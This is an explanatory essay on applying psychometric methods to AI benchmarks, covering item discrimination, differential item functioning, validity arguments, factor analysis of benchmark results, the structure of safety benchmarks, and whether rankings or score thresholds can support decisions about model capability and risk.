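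Discrimination values calculated from models match those from students less well. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), by Chen, Li and colleagues, used 793 items from Cambridge English reading tests, each with a discrimination value from trials with students. They had 42 models answer every item under four sets of instructions, one plain and three telling the model to act as a weak, average or strong student. They treated each combination of model and instructions as a test taker and calculated item-rest correlations. Within each level of the tests, these had a rank correlation of 0.231 with the human values (95% interval 0.168 to 0.300).

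Sampling error explains part of this weak correlation. With 42 independent models, an item's r has a standard error of about 0.15, while the student values had a standard deviation of only 0.13. Even if the true values for models and students were identical, this noise would have limited the correlation to about 0.7. The observed 0.231 is far below that, so the items that separate strong test takers from weak ones probably do differ between models and students.

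The instructions to imitate students contributed almost nothing. Only eight of the 42 models scored progressively higher when imitating weak, average and strong students, and the average gap between weak and strong was 0.56 percentage points. When the team used the four versions of a single model as the test takers, the correlation with values from human test takers averaged −0.006. The correlation was 0.210 with the 42 models under plain instructions, so the signal came from differences between models.

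Model answers may still save some work in human testing. When Chen and colleagues used them to select a fifth of the items for review, the selection contained 41% of the items that discriminated poorly among students, about twice as many as a random selection would. But 74% of the selected items did not have this fault, so the method can only suggest which items to check.

Asking models to judge item difficulty and discrimination works no better. In *Foundational ASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) asked four models to compare pairs of mathematics problems that students had answered online. The best model identified the harder problem 68.6% of the time. When asked which problem better separated strong students from weak ones, every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, with the best at 46.9%.

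### Testing an item for differential functioning

*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that scores for people and models are comparable only if the items measure the same thing in both, a condition that psychologists call measurement invariance. The standard way to check a single item is to look for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if people and models of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly.

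Researchers usually match test takers on ability by their scores. Suppose 200 people and 80 models take the 20-item mathematics benchmark, and the developers suspect that a geometry item with a diagram is unfair to models. They group the test takers by their scores on the other 19 items.

| Score on the other items | People who solve the item | Models that solve the item |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
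| 10 to 14 | 70 of 100 (70%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| 15 to 19 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

At every level, people do better than models with similar scores. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the levels into one odds ratio,

Σ(AD / N) / Σ(BC / N),

where A people at a level solve the item and B do not, C models solve it and D do not, and N is their total. Here the ratio is 3.7, so a person's odds of solving the item are 3.7 times those of a model with a similar score. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. A difference in p is not enough to establish DIF. If the models had matched the people's 50%, 70% and 90%, their p would have been 0.73 compared with 0.68 for people, simply because more of the models have high scores.

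Matching on scores assumes that the other items measure the same ability equally well in both groups. If they do not, the comparison can miss even a large unfair advantage. For example, if the models have memorized a third of the answers, spread evenly over the benchmark, memorization raises their scores on the other items as much as their success on the item under study, and no item shows DIF. Like the item-rest correlation, this method cannot detect a fault that affects all items equally.

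Matching also requires people and models with similar scores. If every model scores 18 or 19 and every person scores below 15, no model can be matched with a person. Twelve models spread over three score levels would leave about four at each level, and fewer independent ones if some of the models are related.

Researchers can avoid matching on doubtful items by using only anchor items, which they have reason to believe work the same way in both groups. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) did this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* to compare language versions of the same benchmark. About 100 models took MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages, and a version of MMLU in seven. The researchers chose as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. They used these anchors to put each non-English version on the same scale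 as the English one, then looked for items whose difficulty still differed.

The team concluded that the changes came from particular items rather than from the language as a whole. But choosing the most stable items as anchors treats stability as a sign of fairness. If translation had made every problem equally harder in Swahili, the adjustment would have removed that effect before the test.

Discrimination was much less stable across languages than difficulty. On MGSM, the average rank correlation between pairs of languages was 0.50 for item difficulty and about 0.10 for discrimination. Within each language, estimates from separate halves of the models agreed strongly, so sampling error seems unlikely to explain the difference. That check would be stricter if related models were always in the same half. Still, translation alone seems able to change which items distinguish stronger models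 from weaker ones.

Whether an item with DIF is unfair depends on the construct the benchmark is meant to measure. If the construct includes reading diagrams, the geometry item shows a real weakness in the models and should stay. Otherwise, the developers should describe the figure in words.

### What holds within a stated set of models

Developers can avoid many of these problems by limiting their claims to the models they tested. Pall found that 148 items separated none of the 12 models. This finding describes only those models' marked answers, so it holds even if the models were not randomly sampled, are not independent and do not resemble people. Shared ancestry also does not matter to someone who only wants to choose among the 12.

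Two models can be compared without results from any others. Suppose model A solves 40 items that model B misses, and B solves 20 that A misses. If the two were equally good and the items independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1% of the time. Pall's 406 questions may not be independent, however, because they came from only 34 documents.

Rankings can also stay nearly the same when items are selected with poorly chosen statistics. Dhar and colleagues selected the half of each benchmark that their statistical models rated most informative, then used it to rank AI models that had played no part in the selection. On MGSM, the median rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.97 when they selected by difficulty alone and 0.95 when they also used discrimination. On MMLU, adding discrimination lowered the correlation from almost exactly 1 to 0.83. These correlations are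 high partly because each subset is half of the benchmark it is compared with, but they suggest that developers who want a shorter test should rely more on difficulty than on discrimination.

Developers who make the narrower claim cannot call an item hard in general, assume that it will distinguish between next year's models, or say that a model has reached a human level. They should publish the names and versions of the models with the item statistics, and recalculate the statistics when the set of models changes.

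## From a sound set of questions to a claim about capability

Developers can limit their claims to the models they tested and still overstate what those models can do. Suppose the mathematics team expands its benchmark to 400 questions that follow the blueprint. The answer key is correct, and every question separates strong models from weak ones. A model answers 340 questions (85%) correctly. How much more evidence the team needs depends on what it wants to conclude from that score.

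### One score and three claims

Following Michael Kane's approach to validity, the team would check three inferences. The first, scoring, turns the model's answers into a score. The second, generalization, uses that score to infer how the model would score on other questions of the same kind, under other reasonable test conditions. The third, extrapolation, uses that result to infer how the model would perform outside the test.

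| Claim | Inferences it relies on | Evidence the team still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers these questions | Scoring | Proof that the marking program accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones |
| The model can reason mathematically | Scoring, generalization, some extrapolation | Results on new questions and in other formats, signs that it does not use shortcuts, and correlations that fit the ability |
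| The model can check a shop's orders | All three, with a longer extrapolation | Results on real orders |

If the marking is fair, the claim that the model answers these questions is unlikely to be wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that any wider claim needs additional assumptions, because a score alone measures at most how well a model performs on one dataset and one task.

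To claim an ability, the team has to treat the 400 questions as a sample of many others it could have written. If they resemble a random sample, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400), or 1.8 percentage points, and the model would probably score between 81% and 89% on a much larger set. That interval allows only for the choice of questions, and a change in test conditions can shift the score far more. In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, AI agents explore unfamiliar games and work out the rules for themselves. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

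Which score is the better measure depends on the construct. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploration, modeling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Memory is not on the list, so one could argue that the higher score measures these four abilities better. But the lower score is more relevant to someone who plans to use the model without OpenAI's software.

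The claim about the shop goes further. Suppose each order involves ten calculations like those in the benchmark. If the model gets each one right 85% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, it completes only 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of the orders without an error. It might do better with a calculator, or worse with badly scanned invoices. The team cannot determine this from the benchmark score, even if it adds more questions.

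In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that the wider the gap between what developers measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need. They distinguish claims about a criterion, which can be measured directly, from claims about a construct, which can only be measured indirectly. For example, if a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they consider it reasonable to infer that it can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but a much greater leap to infer that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Even the smaller inference needs checking, because the olympiad's problems do not require linear algebra.

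Salaudeen and colleagues also ask whether a claim relies on a construct at all. The mathematics team could test many models on real orders and show that those with higher benchmark scores make fewer mistakes. That would support a narrow claim about orders even if the team could not show that the benchmark measures mathematical reasoning, but the team would have to repeat the study for every new job. If it could show that the score measures mathematical reasoning, and that several jobs depend mainly on that ability, one body of evidence would support claims about all of them.

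### What factor analysis does

Factor analysis helps with the claim about ability. It is a way to look for a smaller number of unobserved influences, called factors, that could have produced the correlations between items. These are invented correlations between four items.

| | Algebra 1 | Algebra 2 | Geometry 1 | Geometry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Algebra 2 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
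| Geometry 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Geometry 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1 |

It takes two factors to produce this pattern. An item's loading is how strongly it depends on a factor. If each item has a loading of 0.8 on its own factor, two algebra items correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the two factors correlate at 0.25, an algebra item and a geometry item correlate at 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.16. Each factor explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in its items. The other 36% comes from chance or something specific to the item.

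In a confirmatory analysis, researchers decide beforehand which items should depend on which factor and test whether the data fit. In an exploratory analysis, they let software estimate every item's loading on every factor. To choose the number of factors, they often keep only those that explain more variance than factors found in random data of the same size. The software would report two groups of items here, and a person would have to notice that one is about algebra and name the factor.

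Factor analysis can show that a test measures more than one skill even when its alpha is high. The earlier test that was half algebra and half spelling had an alpha of 0.98, but a factor analysis would separate the algebra items from the spelling items.

### Answers in bAbI, kinds of thinking in MMLU-Pro

bAbI's Task 15 is meant to test basic deduction. In one item, the model reads, among other facts, that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must say what Emily is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* applies factor analysis to models' results on about 1,000 of these items and groups the items by their loadings on the three main factors. The groups matched the items' correct answers almost perfectly.

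| Correct answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 221 | 3 | 0 |
| Wolf | 6 | 326 | 0 |
| Sheep | 0 | 0 | 240 |

The logic is the same whichever animal is the answer, so a test of deduction should not divide this way. The team attributes the split to some models favoring particular animals, perhaps because wolves are a common thing to fear. Without deducing anything, a model that always answered "wolf" would score 33% on these items, and one that always answered "cat" would score 22%. The pattern comes only from models that make mistakes, so it does not show that no model can do the deductions.

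In MMLU-Pro, the team interpreted the four factors that best explained the differences between models.

| Suggested ability | Example of an item |
|---|---|
| Formal, quantitative modeling in several steps | Find the voltage that a transformer needs at full load |
| Recall of subject knowledge and simple reasoning | Name the Federal Reserve's instruments of control |
| Understanding and explaining concepts | Explain what "hypothesis testing" means |
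| Applying knowledge to cases | Explain how a lower price might reduce demand |

Items from the same subject, such as physics or psychology, could depend on different factors. The team concludes that the factors reflect kinds of reasoning more than subjects, which supports the MMLU-Pro developers' aim of requiring more reasoning than MMLU did. This description fits some factors better than others, since recall is hardly reasoning. The labels are also tentative. GPT-5 proposed each label after reading the 100 items with the largest loadings on that factor, and the team then revised it. A language model can find a plausible theme in almost any 100 questions, so the labels would be more convincing if someone who knew only the labels could predict the loadings of other items.

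### Safety benchmarks that depend on reasoning

BenchMIRT applies a similar analysis to many benchmarks at once. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, released it in September 2026. It extends item response theory to several abilities. With two, a common form of the model is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d))),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are an AI model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ describe how strongly the item depends on each, and a higher d makes the item harder. Suppose an item in a safety benchmark has an a of 0.3 for safety, an a of 1.5 for reasoning and a d of 0. A cautious but weak model, one unit above average in safety and one below in reasoning, has a 23% chance of getting it right. A reckless but capable model with the opposite profile has a 77% chance.

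Ai2's *BenchMIRT* analyzed data from 100 language models on over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten belong to Ai2's safety suite. The software was not given these categories, but it found two main dimensions that matched safety and general reasoning, and it found them again each time Ai2 repeated the analysis. Most but not all of the benchmarks matched their stated purpose.

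| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | What Ai2 found |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | Depends much more on reasoning than on safety |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge, such as how to misuse a biological agent | Models that reason better get lower scores |
| HarmBench | Compliance with harmful requests | Most questions reflect safety, but those on copyright do so much less |
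| WildJailbreak | Refusal of harmful requests and acceptance of harmless ones | Harmful requests reflect safety, harmless ones reflect reasoning |

One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A model that confuses the two can give the wrong answer without any prejudice about age. On WMDP, by contrast, a model with no knowledge of biology looks safe, because Ai2 counts it as a success when a model refuses or fails to give the dangerous information. Ai2 concludes that a single score can combine several signals, not that these benchmarks are faulty.

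Ai2 chose benchmarks of two kinds, so it is less surprising that the analysis found two dimensions. Repeating the analysis on the same data shows that the estimates are stable, but not that safety is one ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) takes the view that safety benchmarks target varied harms rather than one underlying competence. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analyzed results within HarmBench for a different set of models and rejected the idea that a single factor explains them, but could not establish what the additional factors represent. One overall safety score from such a benchmark may therefore hide that a model refuses one kind of harmful request and accepts another.

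### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Factors come from a single set of scores, so developers also need to compare them with other tests. Evidence is convergent if tests of the same ability agree, and discriminant if tests of different abilities agree less. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a University of Oxford thesis by Ryan Kearns, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, whose scores should predict each other better than they predict scores on a geography quiz.

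In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed testing several abilities with several methods, so that researchers can tell whether scores agree because they measure the same ability or because they come from the same method. Suppose developers test mathematics and history, each with multiple-choice and written answers. The table shows invented correlations for three possible explanations of the scores.

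| Tests compared | Separate abilities | Answer format | General strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different format | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Different subject, same format | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Different subject and format | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A developer who compared only the two mathematics tests would find 0.80 in both the first and last columns, so they could not tell a mathematical ability from general strength.

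The study of MMLU-Pro made such a comparison. The team predicted that scores on the quantitative factor would correlate with both GPQA and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and that scores on the factor for applied cases would correlate more strongly with GPQA. The results broadly matched these predictions. Scores for recall and conceptual understanding correlated less with both benchmarks, which the team counts as discriminant evidence.

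A low correlation between two tests can also mean that a score is noisy. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.9 and both reliabilities are 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.81. If one reliability falls to 0.5, perhaps because most of that test's items have become too easy, the observed correlation falls to 0.60, even though the abilities are just as closely related. The team calls its findings descriptive rather than definitive.

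### Separating ability from model size

Discriminant evidence is scarce for language models because the strong ones tend to do well on everything. One earlier study that Kearns reviews could not sort the benchmark results of 591 models into abilities known from research on people. It instead found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation. Kearns suspects that such factors are mostly proxies for a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

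Computer scientists use scaling laws to predict a model's performance from its size. A newer version uses principal component analysis to condense many benchmark scores into a few numbers, then predicts performance on other tasks from those. This method treats all variation in the scores as meaningful. Factor analysis allows for errors specific to one test, such as those caused by an awkward answer format, but does not account for model size. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines scaling laws with factor analysis. In it, size influences several capabilities, and these capabilities, along with error, influence the scores. Scores follow an S-shaped curve with a floor for guessing, as in item response theory.

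Kearns fitted this to results from 4,395 models on 19 groups of multiple-choice puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The rank correlation between scores on two groups averaged 0.64. It still averaged 0.48 after Kearns controlled for model size, so size only partly explains why models that do well on one task do well on others.

In a standard factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and seemed to involve simple counting and parsing, common-sense understanding of language, and multi-step reasoning. The S-shaped curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, because a version with the curve but no information about size split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns argues instead that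 including size exposed the dominant factor as an illusion. Including size improved the measures that weigh fit against complexity but made the other measures of fit slightly worse.

To test predictions, Kearns left out each group of puzzles in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He then used the weakest 80% of results on the missing group to predict the strongest 20%.

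| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Kearns's capabilities | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

Both methods that use other scores clearly beat size alone on average. Kearns's method beat principal components on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of its advantage came from a single group of questions about the order of events. The test also used only BIG-Bench Hard, where every question has the same format, so it does not show that the capabilities predict scores on other benchmarks, let alone success at a job.

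Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied confirmatory factor analysis to over 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. They found that the usual way of reporting results underestimates how strongly benchmarks are related. They also found items whose results were more alike than the shared abilities could explain, as happens when several questions refer to one passage. Both findings make it harder to treat each benchmark as an independent measurement of a separate ability.

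### The case for ranking without a construct

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks on grounds that need much less evidence. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he accepts that test scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, especially in comparison with people. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." In an essay on the book for the institute, he argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, because rankings carry over to new data and scores do not.

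His best evidence comes from image recognition. When researchers collected new test images for ImageNet, the benchmark that dominated the field in the 2010s, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. Other researchers built a deliberately different dataset called ImageNot, trained the main ImageNet designs on it from scratch, and found the same ranking. Correcting answer keys has often left rankings similar too.

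Developers should also build benchmarks differently if the goal is to rank models. The institute's page *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that when labelers are unreliable, collecting just one label per item is best. Suppose a team can pay for 3,000 labels on true/false questions, each label is right 80% of the time, and two models have true accuracies of 85% and 80%.

| Use of the labels | Scores | Gap in standard errors |
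|---|---|---|
| Three per question, 1,000 questions | 78% and 74% | 2.1 |
| One per question, 3,000 questions | 71% and 68% | 2.5 |

The extra questions make the ranking more certain even though they move both scores further from their true values. This holds only if the label errors are unrelated to the models' mistakes.

Hardt does not claim that rankings of language models are equally dependable. Developers train on different parts of the internet, so one model may have been better prepared for the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found that even benchmarks of similar skills ranked them differently. When they first gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark, the rankings agreed much better, and one factor, related to model size, dominated the results. This factor makes models easier to rank but leaves little evidence of distinct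 abilities, which is why Kearns tried to remove it. The method also ranks models by what they can do after the extra training, and that ranking may differ from their ranking as released.

Combining several tasks into one ranking causes another problem, because adding weak models can change the order of the top ones. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two weak models are added that rank below both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt notes that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top models in this way.

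### Decisions that need more than a ranking

Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* compares the two uses of a score to a compass, which only has to point the right way, and a certificate, which has to justify trust. A ranking is enough for a developer who wants to know whether a change in training helped, or for a company choosing between two models for tasks like those in the benchmark. But it doesn't show whether the better model is good enough, or how a model compares with human experts. The comparison with experts requires reference scores like those in the biology tests.

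Koyejo adds that different mistakes harm different people. A developer who misreads a ranking wastes some training, but if a model passes a safety check it should have failed, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the decision. A company can try a model before committing to it, but a regulator often has to decide before anyone uses it. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks are among the tools for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of security if the benchmarks do not capture the risk.

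Deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold requires a test score whose level is meaningful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results from two tests of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |

Astra scores higher than the older model on both tests. But it solves everything on ExploitBench and less than half of ExploitGym, so we can't tell from either percentage alone how much damage an attacker could do with it. An 80% threshold would separate the two models on ExploitBench, but on ExploitGym both would fall below it and count as safe. OpenAI was also concerned that the models might have seen the older flaws in training, so it built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws found in the previous three months and ran further expert evaluations.

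To justify a threshold, a developer would need evidence that links scores to real attacks, such as results from trials against well-defended systems. A score below the threshold would still not prove that a model is safe. With a threshold of 80% on ARC-AGI-3, the same model would have passed or failed depending on whose software ran the test.
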